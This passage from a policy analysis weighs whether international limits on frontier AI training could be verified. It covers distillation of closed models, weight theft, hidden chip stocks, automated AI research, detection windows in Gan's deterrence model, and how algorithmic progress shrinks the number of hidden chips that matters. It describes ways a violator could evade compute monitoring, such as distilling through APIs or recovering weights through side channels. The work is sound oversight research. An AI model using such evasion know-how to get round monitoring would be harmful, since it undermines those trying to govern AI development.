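Distillation can produce impressive results on a narrow test. A model of this size distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8 for R1 itself. Across a broad range of skills, Epoch estimates, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, also thinks the copies do not match the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

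Distillation may also be losing importance. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes it as a way to start post-training, after which a developer still has to do a great deal of reinforcement learning. Distillation mostly helps followers catch up. A student can occasionally beat its teacher, as when Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was briefly ahead of its larger Opus, but a cheater could not rely on that for a breakout.

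If distillation cuts the compute needed about fivefold, 10,000 hidden chips could do the work of 50,000 for some purposes, so a chip count would considerably understate what the programme could do. The concern on the absolute yardstick is that a distilled model may acquire a dangerous skill without the original's safeguards, as Anthropic warns. That concern is greater if, as Epoch expects, the savings are largest for narrow skills.

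The evidence is in the records of the company whose model the violator copies. Anthropic says it identified the three developers from IP addresses and request metadata, and that it caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. Inspectors counting chips would not have seen any of this. Ansari finds that no jurisdiction he examined has an independent technical way to check whether developers have used distillation or further training to get around a compute threshold.

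A cheat could avoid leaving such records by copying an open model on its own chips. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open models may be easier to learn from. But a cheat who relies on open models mostly gains skills that anyone can already download. Copying a closed model adds more, and its owner might notice. Distillation therefore makes compute an incomplete measure, and an agreement would need AI companies to monitor for it.

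### Small models for military use

Armed forces do not always need a general model. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reviews dozens of Chinese papers. In one, members of a Chinese military unit distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarised computer code about as well as GPT-3.5 did. In another, engineers at a state-owned electronics group shrank a surveillance model to run on processors inside street cameras, where it could pick out faces in poor light.

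A February 2026 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that Russian developers were adapting open Chinese models for the war in Ukraine, including for intelligence processing and reconnaissance, on systems cut off from the internet. Wildeford cites the analysis in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*.

Cheung gives no compute figures, but a model that fits inside a camera is unlikely to have needed a frontier training run. A small model that helped drones find their targets could matter more in a war than a much larger one that writes essays, and limits on large training runs would not restrict it. Scher and colleagues would even let the authorities approve larger runs for self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A vehicle that recognises people and other vehicles has some of the capabilities a weapon needs, so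 inspectors would have to closely monitor the runs approved for self-driving vehicles.

A narrow military model usually doesn't violate these agreements, because they limit frontier AI. Similarly, the Soviets could still aim their long-range missiles at Western Europe under the INF Treaty. Such omissions are not a flaw in the standard for judging breaches. Governments that want to restrict targeting software need a separate agreement about weapons, which would be extremely hard to verify.

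### Running a model for longer

Developers can often improve a model's answers by letting it work on a problem for longer or make several attempts, which is called inference scaling. This requires chips and electricity but does not change the model's weights, so limits on training compute do not cover it, however much a government spends on it.

Epoch's index gives a rough idea of how much it helps to spend more compute on each answer, as OpenAI does in the "Pro" versions it sells of some models. The Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 score 0.5 to 1.6 points higher than the ordinary ones. These gains are much smaller than the 8-point gap between open and closed models, and smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. But this comparison may understate the effect, because the ordinary versions already spend a long time on hard problems, and a government with a single important target,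 such as a rival's military network, could afford to spend far more than a paying customer.

Barnett thinks inference scaling might make models dangerous enough to require monitoring of their use. He adds that if inference scaling takes a lot of compute, it may be feasible only on large clusters, which monitors would already be watching. Inference scaling therefore looks like the easiest of these problems to fit into Nitze's standard. Monitors would need to limit how many unmonitored chips a country has, whatever the chips are used for.

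### Stealing the weights

A thief could skip the training run by copying a leading model's weights, which are just a large file. There seems to be no public record of anyone stealing a leading closed model's weights, which may mean that nobody has or that the victims kept quiet. The American government was worried enough to order officials to help companies protect their models from theft and copying, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, though its explicit concern was distillation.

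Any trace of a theft would probably be in the victim's computer logs, since the thief's stock of chips does not change. A party to an agreement could also take its own model out of a monitored data centre and run it in secret. Barnett warns that even tamper-proof records of training might not reveal the removal, because an attacker can sometimes recover weights from a chip's physical behaviour, such as its power use. A developer with access to the building would find this much easier than an outsider.

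By the relative yardstick, the gain from theft is limited, because it lets a follower match the victim's model but not surpass it. The thief still needs chips to run many copies. The victim can respond by assuming its rival has the model and fixing whatever weaknesses the model could exploit.

If the model is dangerous no matter who has it, there may be no adequate response. A promise to delete the weights would offer little assurance, since nobody could verify it. Governments could try to monitor every cluster able to run the model, but Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult when a few chips are enough. In that case the standard fails for theft, because even discovering the theft the next day might be too late to deny the thief any benefit. This strengthens the argument for preventing such models from existing, and for guarding them much better if they do.

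### AI systems doing AI research

A country could run a permitted model in a declared data centre and direct it to invent better training methods. This would involve no hidden chips and might not break any limit on training compute, although it would break the ban on such research that Scher and colleagues propose. The result could be a few pages of text that make every chip in a hidden site more useful.

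Barnett argues that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone. The strongest objection to this prediction is that research also requires experiments. Epoch points out that developers need a lot of compute to test whether a new method still works at larger scales, which is one reason experiments take most of their computing budgets. If that remains true, automated research would still involve training runs that monitors could look for. If small tests are enough, a cheater could stay below the 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would require a report.

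In April 2026, Epoch described the advantage leading companies got from using AI in their own research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. The estimate could already be too low, because models have improved since then.

Monitors could hardly tell forbidden research from ordinary programming without reading what people ask a model to do. Barnett suggests detecting forbidden kinds of work, or allowing only approved models to run. Either would be intrusive, and the second would help only if none of the approved models could do the research. Interviews with researchers would also reveal less, because there are few people to interview when a small team directs thousands of copies of a model.

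If automated research can succeed without large experiments, it defeats the standard more completely than theft does, because monitors may have nothing to find even afterwards. The evidence does not yet show that it can. But a government that relied on its rival having only 10,000 hidden chips would have to reconsider what those chips could do, even if its count was correct.

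## How early must a violation be found?

Monitors who find a secret training run while it is still going may be able to get it stopped. A month after it ended, the discovery would be what Daley called information rather than a warning, because it would come too late to stop the run.

The time available to find a violation depends on how many chips the violator has hidden. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take five months on 100,000 H100s, but only about two weeks on a million. A large hidden stock is easier to find than a small one, but once training starts there is much less time to find it.

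Stopping a training run near the end may achieve little. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a violator who has to stop after 80 per cent of a run keeps a model trained with 80 per cent of the compute, which is probably not much worse than the finished one. Monitors would do better to find the chips before training begins, when the violator has only the hardware.

Daley wants chips to report on their own work while a run is in progress, and a rapid procedure for challenging anything suspicious. Monitors could use these reports to detect a forbidden run in a declared data centre within days, but they would get no reports from chips they don't know about.

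### What uses up the response window

Four things have to happen before the window closes: detection, confirmation, a political decision, and the response itself.

Nuclear monitors were often slow to detect violations. Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that early inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency focused on facilities that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Outsiders discovered these secret weapons programmes, or governments abandoned them, before any produced a bomb, though Iraq came close. Building a bomb takes years, so even slow monitors could find a violation in time, but a violator of an AI agreement with 100,000 hidden chips might need only months.

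Confirmation takes time because the first evidence is usually ambiguous. Baker and colleagues note that ambiguous findings and attribution remain problems even with good monitoring methods. In 1963, seismologists could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Daley recounts that the United States wanted seven inspections a year to settle such cases, and the Soviet Union offered three. Similarly, a warm building that draws 20 megawatts could be a secret AI site or a cryptocurrency mine. The quickest way to find out is to go inside, but the owner can delay entry.

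Then a government has to decide what to do. A critic of Plan A, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, complains that the plan gives no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying each other's data centres. The critic adds that radar gives clear warning of a missile launch, while the evidence of danger from AI might be the opinions of experts who notoriously disagree. One of the plan's authors replied that governments could muddle through case by case, and that this would still be better than no agreement. That may be true, but deciding this way takes up time needed to respond before the cheating becomes militarily significant.

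Responding to a violation can also be slow. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START as perhaps the closest existing treaty to one limiting AI development, and START required six months' notice of withdrawal. Under a similar rule, a government that decided to restart its own paused programme would have to wait six months, unless the treaty allowed it to act sooner against a proven violation.

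### A paused leader and a follower six months behind

Gan, an economist, models how long the whole window might be in a single-author working paper dated November 2026. In the scenario, two countries agree to pause AI development for 36 months. The leader already has an AI that can do the work of a machine learning engineer, and the follower is six months behind. Gan asks how long the follower would need to catch up if it secretly continued development while the leader kept to the pause.

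The answer is 12 months rather than six because the follower slows down once the leader stops. The follower normally advances by doing its own research and by picking up methods from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. In the model, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. After the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy each month, and towards the end it must rely almost entirely on its own slower research.

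In a simplified version, the follower's own research closes *a* units of the gap each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of whatever gap remains. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

Suppose the gap is 30 units, and each month the follower's research closes one unit and diffusion closes 13 per cent of the remaining gap. The formula then gives about 12 months for the follower to catch up. That is about twice the six months it would need at its initial speed of 4.9 units a month, because diffusion closes fewer units as the gap shrinks.

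Gan then lets compute grow during the pause. The number of chips doubles every six months whether or not anyone uses them for research, and quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause therefore does its own research twice as fast as it would have at the start. Neither country's models have improved during that year, so the leader appears to have the same lead, but it has less time to react.

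The leader can restart while still ahead if detecting the violation and restarting together take less time than the cheater needs to catch up. If the pause is due to end before the cheater catches up, the leader restarts anyway. The first two columns of the table are Gan's. The others subtract two months for restarting and six months for a notice period like START's.

| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Months to catch up | Latest detection if restarting takes two months | Latest detection with six months' notice |
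|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 10.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 6 | 10.3 | 8.3 months | 4.3 months |
| 12 | 8.6 | 6.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.1 months | 1.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 | 3.7 months | Already too late |

Monitors who take ten months to find a violation are barely adequate at the start of the pause, provided the leader can restart in under two months. A year into the pause, the same monitors would report a violation more than a month after the follower had caught up. A detection standard fixed when the agreement was signed would therefore no longer protect the leader, even if the monitors still met it.

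These deadlines are generous because Gan's model treats every finding as true and public, so confirmation takes no time. In practice, the months spent arguing over a suspicious building would have to fit within the same deadlines.

The window shrinks in this way only if the violator's compute keeps growing or its algorithms improve. The research that Gan's follower does itself would take about 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. A government might conceivably hide that much, but the amount doubles every six months. A violator with a fixed stock of hidden chips would not speed up like this unless it found better algorithms. Tracking every new chip would therefore help to stop the window from shrinking, unless the violator could divert chips from declared data centres.

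An agreement could also stop the legal stocks from growing. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would cap chip production. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* mentions a version of Plan A that would restrain AI mainly by limiting compute. That version would address Tom Davidson's objection that Plan A accumulates chips that developers could quickly turn to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. Gan assumes that compute grows, so a cap of this kind would remove the main reason the window shrinks in Gan's model.

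### Why cooperation ends at month 18.9

A long window does not help much if monitors rarely find violations within it. Monitoring also costs money, and each country will pay only so much for an agreement. Gan combines these points by giving each outcome a score. A country scores 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival does not respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances.

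If the leader catches the follower in time and restarts, both are back in the race and score 1.0. When the chance of that is 32 per cent, the follower's expected score from cheating is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or 2.5, the same as from complying. At any higher chance, the follower can expect to score more by complying.

Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, since that is all it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 buys monitoring that takes 18 months on average to find a violation. Such monitoring has a 32 per cent chance of finding one within 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the follower can catch up faster than that, better monitoring could still deter it, but would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the planned 36-month pause.

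A 32 per cent chance of detection is close to the 30 per cent that Krass thought might be enough to deter a secret nuclear test. The International Atomic Energy Agency's modelling standards set a target of about 90 per cent for detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). In Gan's example, even the best monitoring that the countries would pay for has only about a 50 per cent chance of finding a violation within 12 months, so a government that insisted on 90 per cent would not sign on the first day. A 32 per cent chance is enough to deter the follower if it makes the same calculation as Gan. If it cheats anyway, it has a 68 per cent chance of success, and a government that thinks a single secret programme could cause a catastrophe has good reason to want a higher chance of detection.

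The date moves a great deal when Gan changes the inputs one at a time.

| Change to the example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes one month instead of none | Month 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | Month 25.5 |
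| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |

Cheaper monitoring helps because the same money buys faster detection. The model stops applying at 31.8 months, because by then the pause will end before a new violator could catch up. Each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months, so settling in advance who decides and what happens next could be very valuable.

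Under matched safety research, the follower promises to do as much work on making AI safe as the leader does, and monitors check that it does. This makes cooperation less risky but does not slow a secret programme. In Gan's illustration, cooperation's score rises from 2.5 to 2.6, so both countries have more to lose by cheating and are willing to spend more on monitoring. The critical window falls from 6.9 months to 5.4. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the price of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

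The last row of the table may be the most worrying for a real agreement. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, because it depends less on copying. An agreement could still start in that case if monitoring cost half as much. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up with a paused United States in around six months. If that estimate is right, the agreement in Gan's example would fail on the first day at the original monitoring cost.

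None of these dates is a forecast. The model's 18 months from an automated engineer to the final milestone, and its 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way, come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which gives them "for the sake of example". The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are also that group's judgements. Gan chose the scores and the price of monitoring. The scores depend on the values placed on survival and strategic control, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide those values.

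The finding that the window shrinks is more certain than any particular date. The window shrinks because both countries' models stay frozen while the follower's compute grows. Doubling the 18 months to 36 moves the end of cooperation only to month 19.1.

### Does the leader lose anything by being overtaken?

All these deadlines assume that the leader has lost once the follower passes its frozen position. Gan points out that the simulation itself does not show this. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader ignores it for the full 36 months. The follower passes the leader after a year. The leader then restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. (The milestone is a model that surpasses human scientists in every field.)

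This happens because the follower has nobody to copy after it passes the leader, and at the same level of capability its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed. The leader restarts with 64 times the compute it had when the pause began, and does in under four months what would have taken 18 months.

If reaching that milestone first is all that matters, the follower's two-year lead gained it nothing, and monitors did not need to find the violation. The 12-month deadline makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. A follower might, for example, use its better model to attack the leader's networks or weaken its nuclear deterrent before the leader finished. Whether it could do so depends on military technology and can't be determined from Gan's equations.

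The deadline is even harder to define when two countries have equally good models. Either one passes the other as soon as it cheats, so Gan has to choose how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead equals the first 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4. If six months' worth is enough, cooperation can never start. Whether an agreement is possible therefore depends on which figure is closer to the truth, and nobody knows.

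The absolute yardstick can set an earlier or later deadline than the relative one. In Gan's model, the follower's programme starts to risk catastrophe when it catches up to the level where the leader stopped, even if it would go on to lose the race. If the halt left a wide safety margin, the danger would begin later and monitors would have more time. But if a model well below the leader's could already help someone make a pathogen, the deadline would fall before the follower caught up.

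### Would restarting the race help?

In Gan's example, the victim can deny the violator its benefit by restarting, because the example assumes that a restart in time returns both countries to an ordinary race. The violator then scores 1.0, instead of the 2.5 it would have scored by complying. The victim also scores only 1.0, but it would have scored 0.6 by waiting, so its threat to restart is believable.

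The threat is less credible when AI is more dangerous. Gan bases the scores on a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the simulation that supplies the catch-up times is run at 80 per cent. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower race alone than join in, and the follower knows it. The threat becomes credible only after both sides have spent 6.1 months on safety research, which makes a race easier to survive. Cooperation can then last from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When Gan lowers the risk in the simulation to 28 per cent, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement holds only until month 0.1.

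A threat to resume the race is least useful to the people who most want a halt, because they think racing could kill everyone, and a rival that has listened to them will doubt that they would start racing again.

The restarted race would also be faster than the one the countries paused. By Gan's equations, development that takes 18 months at full speed without a pause would take about 11 months after a one-year pause and six and a half after a two-year pause, because more unused chips would be available. In *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, one of the plan's authors calls this unused compute "dry tinder" and warns that it could leave the world in more danger than if there had been no slowdown.

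The proposed remedy is to destroy the compute if the deal breaks down. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its own data centres, but each could destroy them before the other seized them. Both would then rely on smaller stores of chips, set aside in advance in proportion to the balance of power before the deal.

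Destroying both sides' data centres would prevent a sudden race, but it is a poor response to a hidden programme because the hidden chips would survive. The 500,000 hidden chips in one branch of Plan A are 0.25 per cent of the world's stock, but if the two sides were left with 10 million chips between them, the hidden chips would make up about 5 per cent of the remaining stock. The critic of Plan A also doubts that governments would use the threat of destruction only against dangerous AI. A country whose economy depended less on AI chips than its rival's might destroy both sets of data centres to come out ahead.

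Shutting down the secret run most directly denies the violator its benefit. This is fairly easy in a declared data centre, where an operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They say that hidden chips, once found, should be monitored or dismantled. But a government that has hidden a site may not let anyone in, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not study penalties for violations. Daley suggests consequences that increase in steps, such as closer inspections or the loss of access to the other side's markets.

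Such penalties are most likely to work during the run, when the violator has spent heavily but does not yet have a finished model. Penalties imposed after the run come too late to stop that violation, though they may still deter the next one. Even if monitors found a five-month run on its first day, a trade penalty would have only five months to change the government's mind, which is not long.

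## How fast does algorithmic progress shrink a significant violation?

A government with 100,000 hidden H100s would need five months to train a model the size of Grok 4 using 2025 methods. Better methods would let it train an equally good model sooner or with fewer chips. So any estimate of how many hidden chips matter goes out of date, and researchers disagree widely about how quickly.

Let *C*<sub>0</sub> be the training compute that some capability needs today, and let *a* be the yearly efficiency factor, the number that divides this requirement each year. (It has nothing to do with the *a* in Gan's formula.) After *t* years the capability needs

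*C*(*t*) = *C*<sub>0</sub> / *a*<sup>*t*</sup>.

The requirement halves about every seven and a half months at *a* = 3 and every two months at *a* = 60. Published estimates of *a* include both values and some outside that range.

### Three times a year or sixty

The usual estimate of algorithmic progress is about threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues derived it in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) from models built between 2012 and 2023. They started with a scaling law that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of training text. They then assumed that each parameter and each piece of text counts for more every year, and estimated the rate of increase that best fitted the data. The total gain over the period was about 22,000-fold.

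That figure is best read as an estimate of past progress. It covers only the first stage of training, and the data end before developers began training models to reason at length. The method also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good software, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post by one of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate, says that correcting this assumption might make the rate up to nine times slower.

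Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a central estimate of 6. Any one test is useful only for a few years, until the best models score nearly full marks, so they combined 38 tests into a single scale and placed 179 models on it. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* is the benefit of adding compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To measure *k*, they needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for only three such families, all versions of Llama, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168, and among the leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first gives 1.77, and *e*<sup>1.77</sup> is about 6.

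Because *k* is in an exponent, a small error in it makes a large difference. Two of the Llama families imply rates of 4× and 5× a year, while the third implies 20×. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1× (no progress) to 50×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the third family but found no good reason to exclude it.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It measures a slightly different quantity, the rate at which the compute needed to match a capability falls once somebody has reached it. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, the author drew a line through the models that had reached that score with record-low compute. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, gives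 about 60.

Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers know it can be done and can train their models on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude such distilled models from their main estimate, whereas MIRI's post includes them. Including them seems right for judging a treaty violation, since a violator would use whatever models it could get.

But some of the lines rest on very few models. At one score, six models released over seven months imply a rate of 30,000 times a year. Epoch AI illustrates how such numbers arise with GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Sustained for a year, that rate would be 5<sup>12</sup>, or some 240 million times. The gap probably arose because Grok 4's developers used a lot of compute inefficiently, not because the whole field's methods improved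 fivefold in a month.

A commenter on MIRI's post suspected that two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, accounted for most of the result. The author reran the analysis without them. The average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the commenter withdrew the claim. Two other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute on each answer.

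Even so, the author and the commenter made similar predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. The author predicted that within a year somebody would match it with a twentieth of that compute, and the commenter predicted about a thirteenth. A twentieth is 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, almost exactly what 16 H100s can do in a year. If the author was right, a cluster too small to be monitored under Scher and colleagues' proposal can now train an equally capable model.

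Some other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from 2026, quotes a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a study of falling prices that implies about 3. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with a much better recent model that used the same compute, and gets between 2 and 5. The forum post's own best guess for all stages of training is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, though its author suggests this guess could easily change. MIRI's post gives 20, with an interval from 2 to 200. Three times a year is probably too slow for a follower who can copy the leaders, but there is little reason to plan around 60 as the normal rate.

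### Do small training runs gain as much?

These estimates mostly assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without some of the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested improved it by a factor of about 8 when combined, compared with the factor of 22 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

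The exception was the Transformer, which replaced an older design, the LSTM, after 2017 and which language models still use. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or a factor of about 2.1 a year. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the gain over the same period might be only 20-fold, or a factor of 1.3 a year.

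If this is right, algorithmic progress helps a cheat with a few chips less than it helps a large developer. But this offers only limited protection, because the runs that gained so little were tiny. A 16-chip cluster performs 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a year, about 15 times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues found a 3,360-fold gain. That is enough to benefit from every algorithmic improvement in their study, so the cluster would miss out only on future inventions that pay off at larger scales.

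The extrapolation is also long, because the largest model they trained had only 29 million parameters. They acknowledge that tuning the LSTM more carefully might shrink the gap. Their study stops in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models.

Better training data may explain much of the progress that new algorithms do not. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in models from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 with improvements in public datasets between 2019 and 2025. On what they call a naive reading, better data accounted for most of the progress up to 2024. Epoch AI also leans towards data as an explanation for why models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. If data is the explanation, monitoring would be harder, because a hidden site can download a public dataset as easily as anyone else.

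### From 10,000 chips to sixteen

Suppose that a dangerous capability needs 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today, and that a cheat is willing to run its chips for a year. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can be expected to find, performs 1.26 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in that time. The cheat therefore has to wait until the requirement has fallen to that amount:

10<sup>27</sup> / *a*<sup>*t*</sup> = 1.26 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so *a*<sup>*t*</sup> = 7.9 and *t* = ln(7.9) / ln(*a*) = 2.07 / ln(*a*).

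At *a* = 3, ln(*a*) is 1.10 and the wait is 1.9 years. For 16 H100s, which perform 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a year, the requirement has to fall by a factor of about 5,000. The natural logarithm of 5,000 is about 8.5, so the wait at *a* = 3 is 7.7 years. The table gives the waits at other rates.

| Yearly factor *a* | Source of the estimate | Wait with 10,000 H100s | Wait with 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
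| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 2.8 years | 11.5 years |
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 1.9 years | 7.7 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 1.2 years | 4.7 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 0.9 years | 3.7 years |
| 60 | MIRI, upper figure | 0.5 years | 2.1 years |

The second site has 625 times fewer chips, but the wait is only about four times as long. Each tenfold cut in the number of chips adds a fixed delay of ln(10) / ln(*a*) years, which is about two years at *a* = 3, 15 months at *a* = 6 and less than seven months at *a* = 60. Making a limit on hidden chips ten times stricter therefore delays a significant violation by the same amount, however strict the limit already is.

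The year of training comes on top of the wait. If progress is fast, the cheat can finish sooner by waiting longer and training for less time. At *a* = 60, a year-long run on 10,000 H100s could start after six months and finish after 18. If the cheat instead waited ten months, the compute requirement would have fallen enough for the run to take only three months and finish after 13. Monitors would then have three months to catch the run instead of twelve. At *a* = 3, the run length that finishes soonest is about 11 months, so the cheat gains almost nothing by waiting longer to shorten the run.

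None of these runs would break a ban on training above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The site with 10,000 chips would get the capability with about an eighth of that compute. Its run would break the licensing rule that *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but the 16-chip cluster's run would not. The treaty limit would stay fixed while the significance level fell below it.

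### Why these dates are not forecasts

The dates for 10,000 chips are more believable than those for 16 because they require only an eightfold gain, and researchers have seen gains that large within a few years. The dates for 16 chips require a 5,000-fold gain on one fixed capability, more than Gundlach and colleagues could account for between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI points out that a rate of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs do not look that different. A given capability may also be impossible below some amount of compute, which the formula does not account for.

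The 60 in the last row applies only to a capability that somebody already has. If an agreement stopped everyone before they reached the dangerous capability, a secret programme would have nobody to copy and would progress more slowly. The lower rates would then be a better guide, though even they may be too high, because they come from years when the whole field was working on the problem.

An agreement could also slow algorithmic progress. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms, and even without that restriction, a limit on large training runs would hold back some discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues note that an invention that looks modest in a small test may be very valuable in a large one, which nobody can learn without running the large test. They think limits on compute, including those set by regulators, could substantially slow algorithmic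 progress.

If an agreement cut *a* from 3 to 1.5, the wait with 10,000 H100s would rise from 1.9 years to about five, and the wait with 16 would rise from under eight years to 21. These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured how much a halt would slow research. The example suggests that slowing research might lengthen the wait more than a tenfold reduction in hidden chips would. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months.

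AI systems that do research could instead speed up algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's post predicts that a shortage of compute would slow them down, but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain within a year at around 15 per cent if AI research becomes automated. At that rate, 16 chips would be enough for a significant violation after nine months.

Better chips would also bring the dates forward. The table assumes that the cheat keeps the same H100s. But *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew about 1.4 times a year. If that continued and the cheat could replace its chips as prices fell, the dollar cost of the required computing power would fall by a factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year at *a* = 3. The money that buys 10,000 H100s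 today would then be enough after 1.4 years instead of 1.9, and the money that buys 16 would be enough after 5.9 years instead of 7.7. These hardware figures are old, and the switch to shorter number formats gave some chips a further gain of up to tenfold.

Hidden chips do not improve with age, so a cheater benefits from better hardware only if it can get new chips past the monitors. A cap measured in H100-equivalents also accounts for better hardware. But satellites detect buildings and cooling equipment, so better hardware makes their job harder. If a new chip did twice as much work per watt, a 10-megawatt site would hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. The detection floor would then rise while the significance level fell.

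### What happens on each yardstick

On the absolute yardstick, the significance level falls as long as anyone, whether the cheat, its rival or a university, keeps finding better methods that a cheat can use. Agreeing to share discoveries does not prevent this. If *a* stayed at 3, a single H100 would be enough for the 10<sup>27</sup> capability in about ten years. Barnett thinks controlling compute would probably stop working at some point like this, for example when one consumer graphics card is enough.

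Algorithmic progress would weaken some kinds of monitoring more than others. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors can keep watching a known data centre however little compute a violation needs, because they monitor each chip in it. Tracking new chips from the factory also continues to work. Finding hidden sites fails first, because monitors have to look for smaller sites among many more buildings. The number of possible violators also grows, as companies and then private groups become able to afford a violation.

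New instruments may arrive too late to help much. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. At *a* = 3, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 400 to 6,600 over those five and a half to eight years. By then, old chips without meters might be enough to train a model that needs thousands of new chips today.

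The relative yardstick gives a different result because the rival benefits from better methods too. Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance each year. The performance effect is that everyone gets better performance for the same money, including those who spend the most. Small developers keep reaching levels they couldn't reach before, but by then the largest developers have reached higher ones, and they usually discover new capabilities first.

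Suppose that a violation matters only if the secret model matches the rival's newest one, and that both sides have equally good methods. The secret model then needs as much training compute as the rival's. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months after 2010, which is fourfold a year. The table starts both yardsticks at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and assumes that this growth continues and that *a* = 3.

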